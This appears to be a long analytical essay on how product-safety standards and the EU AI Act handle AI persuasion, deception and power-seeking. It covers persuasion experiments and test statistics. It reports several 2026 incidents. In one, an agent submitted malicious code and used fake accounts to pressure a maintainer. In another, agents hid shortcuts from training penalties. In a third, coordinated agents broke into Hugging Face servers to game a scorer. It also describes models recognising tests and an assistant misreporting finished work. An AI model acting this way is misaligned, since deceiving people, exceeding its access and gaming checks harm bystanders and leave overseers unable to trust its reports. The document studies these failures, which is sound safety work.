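The driver's case would matter little if chatbots could rarely change anyone's mind. Two large experiments from 2026 give very different impressions of how persuasive chatbots are, mostly because they measured different things.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with skilled human persuaders in four experiments, with 18,978 conversations in total. In the experiments on political attitudes, participants rated a position on British policy from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a partner who tried to persuade them of it, and then rated it again. A typical conversation in the first of these experiments took 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

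| Human persuaders | Number | Shift compared with control, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters included four world champions. They had three weeks' notice, about eight hours of paid preparation and a chance to win £1,000. Forty-three came back for two four-hour coaching sessions, where they could practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. The AI still led by 4.1 points. Its lead disappeared only when the researchers limited it to messages of about 50 words, sent after a minute and a half. Without those limits, it sent nearly 300 words almost at once.

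The AI's advantage therefore seems to come from how much information it can deliver. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how much people changed their views, and inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones. Participants could barely tell the difference, with a correlation of only 0.05 between the share of a partner's claims that were false and the feeling that the partner had "lied or made things up".

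Persuasion also affected how much money people gave away. In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence over the control group, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence. The effects on attitudes faded, though. Among the people Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

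*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people and found that the models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

In these experiments, researchers arranged the persuasive encounter, whereas the budgeting chatbot would have to wait for an opening and hide what it was doing. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested something much closer to that in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot service and recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. Then, for eight weeks, some participants used a version with hidden instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the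 subject could come up naturally. The others used the ordinary version, and at the end some of them had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for one open conversation. In terms of votes on a payment of $1,500 a month, these are shifts of 1 and 21 percentage points. The 1-point shift is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

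The covert chatbot had little effect partly because it seldom raised basic income. It did so in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added news stories and suggested topics to create openings. But even for users who did encounter it, the estimated effect was 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The chatbot's remarks were short, and users whose habits gave it more openings were no more persuaded than the rest. Its users also rated it as slightly more biased than the control group did, and were less willing to keep using it.

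This is good evidence against the idea that a company can quietly change a whole population's views by adding a line to a chatbot's instructions, but it may not apply to other settings. Velez and colleagues kept the instructions restrained, did not train the model to persuade, and studied people who knew they might see persuasive content. A budgeting chatbot would also have many more chances to mention interest rates than a general assistant has to mention basic income.

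The experiment provides less evidence about the loans, because it did not test purchases. A user who asks the budgeting chatbot how to pay the rent has raised the subject of borrowing and wants a long answer. The only difference from the open conversation is that the user does not know about the partner bank.

### Tiny effects on millions of people

If the 1-point estimate is right and 6 million of the chatbot's 10 million users support the cap, 60,000 of those supporters would come to oppose it. If half of them vote, 30,000 votes move from yes to no, and the gap between the two sides changes by 60,000 votes. But the 95% confidence interval runs from a 1.6-point shift in the opposite direction to a 3.7-point shift in the intended direction, so the chatbot could be backfiring, or it could be turning as many as 222,000 supporters against the cap. Velez and colleagues say that effects of this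 size could matter in a close election.

Now suppose the company's safety team uses a scale of the sort that suits a power press:

| Severity | Worst result for one user |
|---|---|
| 0 | No injury |
| 1 | Needs first aid |
| 2 | Needs medical treatment |
| 3 | Permanent disability |
| 4 | Death |

The team multiplies severity by a likelihood score from 1 to 5. The worker's depression has a severity of 2 and, if it is rare, a likelihood of perhaps 2, so it scores 4. The driver's change of mind has a severity of 0, so it scores 0 even with a likelihood of 5, and would still score 0 with 100 million users. A hidden charge of €2 a year for every user would also score 0, although it would cost the 10 million users €20 million a year in total.

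The problem with the €2 charge comes from the severity scale, not from Guide 51's definition of risk. When the severity of injuries from the press was measured in lost working days, many pinched fingers could add up to more than a rare crushed hand. Measuring severity in euros would let small charges add up in the same way, provided the team accepted financial loss as harm. ISO/IEC also warn drafters that low severity of injury does not necessarily mean low risk.

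Changing the scale does not solve the problem for opinions, because there is no obvious unit of harm. Sixty thousand changed opinions cannot be added up like small injuries. They make no difference in a landslide, but in a close vote they decide the law for everybody, including people who have never opened the chatbot. The cap may also be a bad policy, in which case the country is better off without it. A committee could count the result as harm only by taking a side on interest rates. If the company did something wrong, the wrong must lie in how the chatbot changed people's minds, whatever they ended up believing.

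### Article 5 and "significant harm"

The AI Act does address the method of influence. Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(a) has prohibited companies from selling or using an AI system when all of these conditions hold:

- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- The aim or the effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise would not have.
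- This causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

Article 5(1)(b) separately prohibits systems that take advantage of people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability or their social or economic circumstances. This prohibition also requires distorted behaviour and significant harm, but not proof that the person's ability to make an informed decision was appreciably impaired. A company that breaks either rule can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

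The guidelines are not binding, but they are the fullest official reading of these rules so far. The European Commission says the rules are meant to protect individual autonomy and human dignity, so that AI systems do not reduce people to "mere tools for achieving certain ends". The Commission also counts manipulation that no human intended, such as when a system learns manipulative techniques from its training data or because they earn higher ratings from the people who give feedback during training. It makes an exception for manipulative behaviour that is merely incidental, if the provider has taken suitable precautions.

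The Commission is stricter on harm. It lists physical, psychological, financial and economic harm, and accepts that these may be compounded by broader harm to society. The Act does not define "significant", so the guidelines suggest considering severity, cumulative effects, scale, the vulnerability of those affected, and how long the harm lasts. Although scale is relevant, the Commission also writes that "the individual effects should be always material and significant in each case". On that reading, regulators cannot add up millions of trivial effects to reach the threshold, and the €2 charge falls outside Article 5 for much the same reason that it scored zero on the severity scale.

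The worker has the best case of the three, probably under Article 5(1)(b), where his debts and his depression would count together. The Commission accepts that even temporary over-indebtedness can be a specific economic situation, and one of its examples is an algorithm that targets people in poor postcodes with advertisements for predatory financial products.

The teacher's €400 is a financial harm, but probably not a significant one unless she has very little money. She would do better under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, the EU's main law against misleading sales methods. The Commission points out that consumer law has no threshold of significant harm. A practice need only be likely to change an average consumer's decision to buy, and authorities need not prove that it did.

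Consumer law does not help the driver because he bought nothing. The EU's rules on political advertising might require the company to disclose that it was campaigning, whether or not it caused harm. But his case under Article 5 fails on the last condition, because the Commission states that manipulative systems are in principle outside the prohibition if they are not reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

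In one of the Commission's examples, a therapeutic chatbot uses subliminal techniques to steer people towards giving up smoking. The Commission earlier describes such techniques as bypassing a person's rational defences and impairing autonomy, yet it places this chatbot outside the prohibition because the discomfort of quitting is temporary and outweighed by the benefit to health. Impairing autonomy is therefore not enough to breach the prohibition, even though protecting autonomy is the reason for it.

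The harm threshold has a practical defence. The fines for breaching the prohibitions are the highest in the Act, and the Commission says authorities should therefore interpret the prohibitions narrowly. Without the threshold, authorities might have to examine a great deal of ordinary marketing, even though the Act's recitals say that advertising is not manipulative in itself.

The experiments also complicate the Commission's distinction between manipulation, which is mostly covert, and lawful persuasion, which is open about its aims and gives accurate information. In the study by Velez and colleagues, the open conversation was about ten times as effective as the covert campaign. A chatbot that announces its aim and then sends 300 words of argument at a time is probably lawful if its facts are right, but according to Hackenburg and colleagues, its users are poor judges of whether they are.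 This chatbot is more worrying than the covert one if the main concern is how far opinions move, but not if the concern is respect for the user.

### Can a person be wronged without being harmed?

If the driver learned about the hidden instruction, he might still think the cap is a bad idea and have no loss to report, but he would have good reason to be angry. Arthur Ripstein's *Beyond the Harm Principle* (2006) describes a similar case. A stranger lets himself into your home while you are out, naps in your bed, and leaves everything clean and undamaged. You are no worse off and may never find out. Ripstein argues that the stranger has still wronged you, because he used something that was yours to control. On this view, the company wronged the driver in the same way, by using judgement that was his to control.

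A critic could reply that people influence each other all the time without stating their motives, and that the driver remained free to look up the arguments himself. That is a fair point about weak influence, and the evidence suggests that covert influence of this kind is usually weak. But attempted burglary is still wrong when the burglar fails to get in. Similarly, if manipulation is wrong because it bypasses someone's reasoning, its seriousness does not depend only on how often it succeeds.

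Consent makes this kind of wrong especially hard to fit into Guide 51. A crushed hand is the same injury whether or not the operator accepted the risk, but a user's agreement can change whether influence counts as manipulation. The European Commission gives the example of a system that uses subliminal techniques to help people learn a language faster, which it considers not manipulative if users understand this and freely agree. Two learners could finish the course with the same vocabulary and habits even though only one was manipulated. Guide 51 defines harm by the resulting condition of the person, property or environment, which is identical in both cases. Committees could avoid the problem by treating interference with a person's rights as harm in itself, but they would then have to specify how to check for it.

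The main objection from standards writers, and a serious one, is that a requirement not to manipulate users is hard to verify. ISO/IEC want each safety requirement to have a stated method for checking it, and advise drafters to minimise subjective terms unless the standard defines them. Their model is a braking system that must stop a vehicle travelling at 20 km/h within a given number of metres. "The system shall not bypass the user's reasoning" has no such number. Gornet and Maxwell (2024) similarly argue in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* that technical standards cannot certify compliance with fundamental rights, because violations depend too much on context and require a judge, though standards can still encourage good practice.

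Test laboratories could not directly measure the effect on users for every update of every chatbot, because it would be too slow and expensive. Velez and colleagues needed thousands of participants and eight weeks, and the confidence interval around their main estimate still reached zero.

The chatbot's replies are easier to test. Velez and colleagues note that covert persuasion has to appear somewhere in them, so outside auditors could send a chatbot the same questions over time and look for a change. In their own study, they did something similar by replaying participants' earlier conversations under the hidden instructions to estimate how often the chatbot would bring up basic income. A laboratory could put a thousand questions about household budgets to the budgeting chatbot, with and without its hidden instructions, and count how often each version recommends the partner bank or criticises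 the cap. A committee could then set a limit on the difference between the versions, which would be about as verifiable as a stopping distance and would not require proof of harm.

Such a test would need access to the instructions, which a certification body could demand but a journalist could not. It would also measure only the difference between two versions, and there is no neutral answer on interest rates to judge either one against. If a chatbot had learned during training that steering people towards loans earned better ratings, deleting the instructions would not stop the steering, and the laboratory would have no version without it for comparison.

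## Deception, malfunction and the evidence from tests

A chatbot that learned in training to steer people towards loans has no broken part and no hidden instruction to delete. Many safety standards are written for harm that begins with a malfunction, so engineers applying them have to decide whether this behaviour counts as one. They also have to show how often the malfunction occurs, usually by running the product many times and counting failures. That method works for a relay, but a system that gives its users false beliefs may also mislead the testers who count its failures.

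### How car standards define a hazard

Carmakers met the first problem early, because driving software can cause a crash while every component works. Guide 51 defines a hazard as any potential source of harm, but ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, counts only sources of harm caused by malfunctioning behaviour. It defines malfunctioning behaviour as "failure or unintended behavior" measured against the design intent, and harm as physical injury or damage to persons. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) points out that these definitions are based on the assumption that a system will be safe if it perfectly carries out its design intent. The paper also proposes a new definition of safety.

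In one of their own examples, a manufacturer had to recall a driving automation system in the United States because it had programmed the system to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 miles per hour, in breach of traffic law. A pedestrian at the crossing would have been in danger, but this was not a hazard under ISO 26262 because the software was working as intended and had not malfunctioned.

ISO 21448, published in 2022, fills part of the gap. It covers the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF) and deals with hazards caused by a *functional insufficiency*. This is either an insufficiency of specification, where the requirements are incomplete, or a performance insufficiency, where the technology is not good enough. An insufficiency can have no effect for years until a *triggering condition* exposes it. Koopman and Widen describe a robotaxi that drove into the long articulated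 bus it was following because it tracked the front half and ignored the back half, which its sensors had detected. The tracking software seems better described as inadequate for buses that bend than as broken, and the bus was the triggering condition.

Engineers who follow ISO 21448 search for unknown hazardous situations until the remaining risk is no longer unreasonable. Koopman and Widen note that this assumes a developer can write a complete enough specification before the vehicle goes on the road.

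### Malfunctioning, inadequate or neither

Suppose an accountant gives 400 invoices to the assistant that learned from users' ratings to report unfinished work as finished. It checks 310 of them against a bank statement and reports that it has checked all 400.

The case for calling this a malfunction starts from the words "unintended behavior". Nobody at the developer wanted false reports. They wanted an assistant that does the job, and the ratings were only a stand-in for that. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, already uses a similar idea. Its *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes alignment as whether a model "reliably acts as intended", including within the limits it has been given. A failure of alignment on this definition is very close to malfunctioning behaviour in ISO 26262.

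Functional safety engineers would call the false report a systematic failure, because the training caused it. The failure may look random because the assistant's replies vary from run to run, but every copy of the assistant has it.

The first difficulty with this is that IEC's category assumes a definite cause. Somebody can usually find the faulty line in a badly programmed interlock, but may have only a plausible guess at the cause of a trained model's behaviour. The second, which ISO/IEC TR 5469 notes, is the lack of a specification in advance. The assistant's developer supplied examples and a reward, and training on them produced the behaviour. If no document states what the assistant should report, the reward is the most precise record of what the developer asked for, and the assistant is doing well by that measure.

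This is also the best argument for calling the assistant inadequate. In the terms of ISO 21448, the ratings were an insufficient specification because they did not separate finished work from work that looked finished. The triggering condition is a user who has no time to check. This diagnosis does not require claiming that a smoothly running system is broken, and from it the developer knows to change the reward and look for other tasks where the work can look better than it is.

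Deception fits poorly into ISO 21448's other category, performance insufficiency, which is a limit of technical capability. A robotaxi with better tracking would have avoided hitting the bus, but a more capable assistant might write more convincing reports, as the travel insurer's new version did.

The insurer's false refusals could also be neither a malfunction nor an inadequacy. If its managers notice them and keep the assistant because it saves money, the behaviour becomes intended, like the rolling stops, and the specification is adequate for the insurer's purposes. In any case, ISO 26262 counts only harm to people's bodies or health, and ISO 21448 uses its definitions of safety and risk, so a false statement about an invoice or a claim creates no hazard under either standard, whatever caused it. Some people would go further and argue that deception is a wrong done to a person, whereas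 malfunction and inadequacy are faults in a thing. BS 8611, the British guide to the ethical design of robots, comes closer to this view by treating deception as an ethical hazard.

For the assistant with the invoices, "insufficient specification" seems the best of the three answers, because it identifies the mistake and who can correct it. But the same behaviour would count as a malfunction if the developer added one sentence to the requirements, saying that the assistant reports a task as complete only if it has completed it. TR 5469's point is about complete specifications, and a developer who cannot write down everything a good assistant does can still write down a few things it must never do. An auditor could check the requirement about completed tasks by counting the 310 invoices, whereas "The assistant shall be honest" would be much harder to check. The insurer has no reason to write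 either sentence unless a standard or a law requires it.

### Redefining the hazard as a root cause

Schnitzer, Hapfelmeier and colleagues (2023) redefined hazard in *AI Hazard Management*. They found the definitions in Guide 51 and ISO 26262 unsuitable for AI as they stood, and drew on ISO 21448. They define an *AI hazard* as an underlying cause of a system's inability to maintain its intended functionality, such as biased training data, overfitting (when a model adapts too closely to its training data) or poor model design choices. They sort hazards by the stage of development when they arise, by whether they are technical, socio-technical or procedural, and by whether they affect only the software or the whole application around it.

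A reward based on users' ratings would fit this scheme well, probably as a socio-technical hazard at the modelling stage. The definition also covers more than accuracy. In an example from Schnitzer and colleagues, the intended functionality of a CV-screening tool includes treating applicants of different genders fairly. A developer could likewise include truthful reporting in a system's intended functionality, and would then have a hazard to address before any user was injured.

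The drawback is that this changes the meaning of "hazard". With the power press, the hazard is ordinarily the moving ram, and the worn clutch is one reason it might move at the wrong time. Under the new definition, the clutch is the hazard and the ram is not, because it is meant to move. The change is easy to miss because Schnitzer and colleagues still describe AI hazards as potential sources of harm. A machine builder and an AI developer could each fill in the "hazards" column of a shared risk assessment correctly and have no entries in common. The new definition also lets the developer say what functionality is intended, so it does not address the insurer example.

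### The UK AI Security Institute incident

A real case from July 2026 is a harder test of these terms. UK AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times across seven models, in which AI agents had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. To measure the models' maximum capabilities, it gave them access to the open internet and switched off their developers' misuse filters.

In 10 of the runs, an agent took action against real people and organisations that had nothing to do with the challenge. UK AISI catalogued 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused, and UK AISI's investigations found no evidence of real-world harm.

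UK AISI and Anthropic describe the behaviour differently. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) states that nobody had instructed the agent to deceive and that "deception emerged as a by-product of pursuing the task". The institute accepts that its own design choices enabled the behaviour to some degree. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs. Anthropic called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). Anthropic's first statement in August, quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), had focused more on the need to discuss how to evaluate capable agents safely. Guide 51 has no counterpart to either "by-product", which describes the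 result of a process, or "dishonesty", which describes a fault in conduct.

| Part of the incident | Closest term in Guide 51 |
|---|---|
| An agent with hacking skills and internet access | Hazard |
| The project and its users come within the agent's reach | Hazardous situation |
| The agent submits malicious code | Hazardous event |
| The agent uses fake accounts to pressure the maintainer | None |
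| The maintainer refuses the code | Harm avoided |

The incident was therefore a hazardous event without harm, which safety engineers would call a near miss. The maintainer's refusal corresponds to the operator pulling a hand clear of the ram in time. This classification assumes that the code could have led to injury or property damage. Malicious code in a public project might end up in a factory controller. But if the code could only copy passwords, even "hazardous event" would be doubtful.

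UK AISI switched off Mythos 5's filters to learn about the underlying model, much as an inspector removes the guard from a press to examine the machine. A defender of the standards could object that they were meant for products as sold, and no company sells Mythos 5 in that configuration. That objection is reasonable for compliance, but the tests can still provide evidence about the model.

It is harder to decide whether Mythos 5 was malfunctioning or inadequate. Much of the evidence points to an insufficient specification. UK AISI had not told the agents to stay off the internet or to avoid deceiving people, and in some runs a misconfigured prompt led the agent to conclude that the challenge had no solution within the rules. But the agent also behaved this way in some runs where it had everything it needed to solve the challenge as intended.

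In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish between the two explanations. They rebuilt the incident in a simulation with no internet access and stopped it just before Mythos 5 submitted the code. At that point the model relied on a written summary of its earlier work, to which they added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Then they either let the model carry on or asked it directly about the maintainer and the rules.

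After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But when it carried on with the task, it attacked anyway in every sample, even after 16 edits. Järviniemi and colleagues then added a section to the summary telling the model not to attack, and it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. With so few samples, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

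The better specification evidently helped a great deal, but it did not remove the behaviour. The comparison with the bus is also weak, because the robotaxi's software had lost track of half a bus, whereas Mythos 5 attacked even when it had enough evidence to answer correctly, most of the time, that an attack would harm a real person. "Unintended behavior with respect to design intent" fairly describes the attacks that remained after a clear instruction, so ISO 26262's idea of a malfunction fits them better than ISO 21448's idea of an insufficiency. This is somewhat uncertain, because an operator would normally put such an instruction in the task itself and not in a summary of past work.

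Järviniemi and colleagues call the pattern "motivated reasoning". They listed 15 kinds of invalid argument that the models gave about the maintainer, and every one supported the convenient conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. For example, Mythos 5 took a file of instructions for an AI coding tool as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, though human programmers routinely use such tools. The researchers suspect that training which favours finishing the task causes this, but describe their evidence as indirect because they had little information about the training. This uncertainty about the cause is the first difficulty with applying "systematic failure" in practice. Five of the six other models in the comparison also attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people, so the cause is unlikely to be a mistake peculiar to one product.

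Guide 51 has no term for the fake accounts themselves. If Mythos 5 had used them to pressure the maintainer into accepting a harmless change, the deception would have been the same, but an assessor working from Guide 51 would have had nothing to record.

### What 3,000 clean tests prove

Suppose a laboratory gives the assistant 3,000 checking tasks and finds no false reports. If the assistant makes a false report with probability *p* on each task, independently of the others, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. That chance is 4.97% when *p* is 0.1%, and lower when *p* is higher. The laboratory can therefore state with 95% confidence that the false-report rate is below about 0.1%.

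The general version is the *rule of three*. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is nearly −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the upper limit on *p* is about 3/*n*.

A limit of 0.1% is not very reassuring for a popular product. An assistant that writes 10 million reports a day could write 2,000 false ones daily and still have a better than even chance of passing all 3,000 tests. The lowest failure rate that IEC 61508 allows as a target is one dangerous failure in a billion hours. To demonstrate that rate by testing, the laboratory would need 3 billion hours, or about 342,000 years, without a failure. Engineers reach such figures by combining data on individual parts and controlling the software design process, which is difficult to imitate when the behaviour comes from training.

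The calculation also requires the tests to resemble ordinary use, and they can fail to do so without any deception. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Anthropic acknowledged that an earlier model's most concerning behaviour appeared only after a 24-hour review, when staff were using the model internally under monitoring. Long-running tasks were hard to reproduce in so short a review.

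### Models that recognise tests

A press works the same way whether or not an inspector is present, but some AI models can recognise when they are being tested and may then behave differently. Suppose the assistant never makes a false report in a test it recognises, and otherwise behaves exactly as it does in use. Then only the unrecognised tests provide any evidence, so only they should be counted when applying the rule of three.

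| Share of the 3,000 tests recognised | Tests that still count | Upper limit on the rate of false reports in use |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 50% | 1,500 | 0.2% |
| 90% | 300 | 1% |
| 99% | 30 | 9.5% |
| All | 0 | No limit |

Occasional recognition does little damage. If a model recognises half of its tests, a laboratory can compensate by running twice as many. Recognition is a serious problem when the model recognises nearly all of them, and the laboratory cannot detect this from its results, which look the same in every row of the table. It is also optimistic to assume that recognition is spread evenly across tests. The tests that offer the plainest temptation to cheat are probably the easiest to recognise. If so, a model could fail to recognise nine tests in ten and still behave well in all the ones that matter.

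Järviniemi and colleagues ran into this problem in a larger experiment based on the incident. They put eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges and counted how often each one tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32% and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in 8%. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 never did.

Neither clean score is easy to interpret. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.5 held back mainly because an attack would run into practical obstacles, so it might attack if the obstacles were smaller. Opus 5.5 mainly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the task, which is a much better reason. But Anthropic's newer models suspected far more often that somebody was testing their alignment, and Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether the models had become better behaved or better at recognising tests.

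It is also unclear how to measure recognition. Mythos 5 mentioned the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs, but when the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified such a test 45% of the time. The question itself may have raised the suspicion. Even a 45% recognition rate would only move the rule-of-three limit from 0.1% to 0.18%, but the difference between the two measures would matter a great deal for a model that rarely mentioned tests and nearly always recognised them.

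Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is. In 89% of its runs, GPT-6 Astra correctly stated that its tool results were fabricated, and it might have been more careful with a real project. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence when a model states that its surroundings are simulated. That seems sensible, because in July 2026 Mythos 5 described real people as simulated and attacked them.

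The wording of test reports should reflect these limits. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, by Souly, Kirk and colleagues, reports "no confirmed instances of research sabotage" by four models working as coding assistants in an AI laboratory. That describes what happened in the tests, and a certificate would have to cover more. In its account of this work, UK AISI says that capability tests measure what a model can do, while alignment tests have to establish what it will do when it has the opportunity, which is a much harder scientific problem.

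### Google's accidental penalty

If a model's behaviour in tests is weak evidence, testers can also look at its reasoning. Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and a false report is easier to catch if the model wrote in those steps that it had skipped 90 invoices. An accident at Google suggests that developers can easily spoil this evidence.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that Google was penalising a model during training for taking shortcuts and mistakenly applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning. The number of shortcuts the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A tester who counted only open admissions would have recorded a large improvement.

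If a factory docked its maintenance crew's pay for every fault they logged, the log would similarly get shorter and the manager would know less about the machines. The gate that pinches fingers also reduces one risk and creates another, but an engineer can still measure both, whereas Google's penalty made the measurement itself less reliable.

Google cites the episode to illustrate why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. A standard could require that policy, and an auditor could check compliance against the training records. IEC 61508 similarly has assessors examine how a company developed its software as well as how the software performs. The requirement would preserve the evidence that written reasoning provides, but that evidence would still be incomplete. At the lower of Google's two figures, the model did not mention about one shortcut in nine.

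## Power-seeking and the calculation of risk

Guide 51 defines risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Engineers can estimate both for an industrial valve, but both are much harder to estimate for a system that acquires access, resources or influence beyond its task. If tests cannot show a developer how often a model misbehaves, the developer cannot supply the probability that the definition requires. Adding a second safeguard, the usual way to lower the probability of harm, also works less well for such a system.

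### Integrity levels

An introductory guide, *Functional safety and IEC 61508* (2004), distinguishes what a safety function must do from how likely it must be to do it satisfactorily. IEC 61508 expresses this likelihood as a safety integrity level from 1 to 4. The level limits dangerous failures per hour if the function works continuously, or the share of emergencies in which it fails if it operates only in emergencies.

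| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | One failure every | Failures when needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 114 years | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 |
| 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 11,400 to 114,000 years | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 |

Engineers estimate how often valves fail by watching many valves for a few years each, since nobody can watch one valve for a thousand years. If an operator runs 1,000 valves for ten years, or 87.6 million valve-hours, and finds 184 faults that would have stopped a valve from closing, the rate is about 2.1 dangerous faults per million hours. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024), a training presentation, uses the same rate for a shut-off valve and its controls, based on data from the Norwegian research organisation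 SINTEF.

A fault like this stays hidden until somebody tests the valve. With one test a year, the average fault goes unnoticed for about six months, or 4,380 hours. The chance that the valve is not working when an emergency comes is therefore about 0.0000021 × 4,380, or 0.0092. It would fail in one emergency in 109, which is just good enough for level 2.

The method works because valves of the same design wear out in much the same way. Software doesn't wear out, so Lundteigen and Rausand's *Concepts and Requirements* relates the bands in the table to random hardware failures. The industrial controls maker Omron's support page *What Does Software Safety Integrity Mean In The Context Of Safety Integrity* reproduces IEC's explanation that engineers can generally show numerically that they have met a target only for such failures, and that assessors generally have to judge software qualitatively.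 When a supplier offers level 3 software, the number describes how strictly the supplier specified, wrote and checked it, not a measured failure rate.

### What a second safeguard is worth

Suppose two safeguards each fail once in 1,000 demands, and either one is enough to prevent the accident. If their failures are independent, both fail together once in a million demands. But some failures have a cause that disables both, such as a power cut or a mistake in the maintenance manual. If *p* is the chance that one safeguard fails and β is the share of its failures with a common cause, then:

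chance that both fail = β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)²

| Common-cause share (β) | Both safeguards fail |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1% | about 1 in 91,000 |
| 10% | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 50% | about 1 in 2,000 |
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 |

If 10% of a safeguard's failures have a cause that also disables the others, adding a second safeguard makes the system about ten times as reliable, rather than the thousand times that full independence would give. A third would hardly help, because the shared cause would still disable all three about once in 10,000 demands.

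These proportions are realistic. In its worked example, the 61508 Association puts two of the valves above in one pipe and assumes a 10% common-cause share. The pair fails in about one emergency in 950, and common causes account for nine-tenths of those failures. The whole system initially reduces risk by a factor of 717, but this falls to 295 if the yearly tests miss some of the faults, including 15% of those in the valves.

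IEC's method for estimating common causes of failure covers hardware, according to its summary of Part 6 of the standard (IEC, 2010). Engineers may not simply multiply failure rates for systematic faults. According to *Rationale*, a guide from the chip maker Microchip, two sufficiently independent elements that qualify for the same level can together count as one level higher, but engineers may apply this rule only once. If two level 2 safeguards each fail once in 1,000 demands, multiplying their failure rates would put the pair beyond level 4, but the pair counts as level 3 at most against systematic faults.

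### Why a system might acquire access nobody gave it

According to the usual argument, AI systems will seek power because it helps them achieve the results developers train them to achieve, even if they do not value power for its own sake. Things such as passwords, money, computing time and not being switched off help overcome obstacles in nearly any task. Training for results therefore tends to favour securing them, whether the task is booking flights or finding software bugs. Writers on AI call this *instrumental convergence*, because very different goals lead to the same means.

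The argument shows only that extra access is often useful. A given system may not detect that more access would help, may have no time to seek it, or may have learned in training not to. An assistant that adds up a column of figures in two seconds gains nothing from an administrator's account. The argument gives engineers a reason to expect power-seeking, but no estimate of how often it will occur.

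The best-documented case so far is the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. In July 2026 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string of characters as proof. OpenAI had tried to cut the agents off from the internet and from one another, but it let them install software from a shared package store called Artifactory. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some were probably impossible.

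OpenAI let METR, an independent evaluator, examine the agents' records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how agents given impossible tasks discovered they could leave messages for one another by creating folders in Artifactory. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and copied four private code repositories. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. They recognised the attack was outside their task but joined anyway.

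Much of this fits the theory. No agent was assigned to take over servers, and the agents used access as a means to a passing score. They also turned to server access where ordinary means had failed. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks that came up on the message board were among the 198 unsolved ones, which makes an unsolved task about 47 times as likely to come up as any other.

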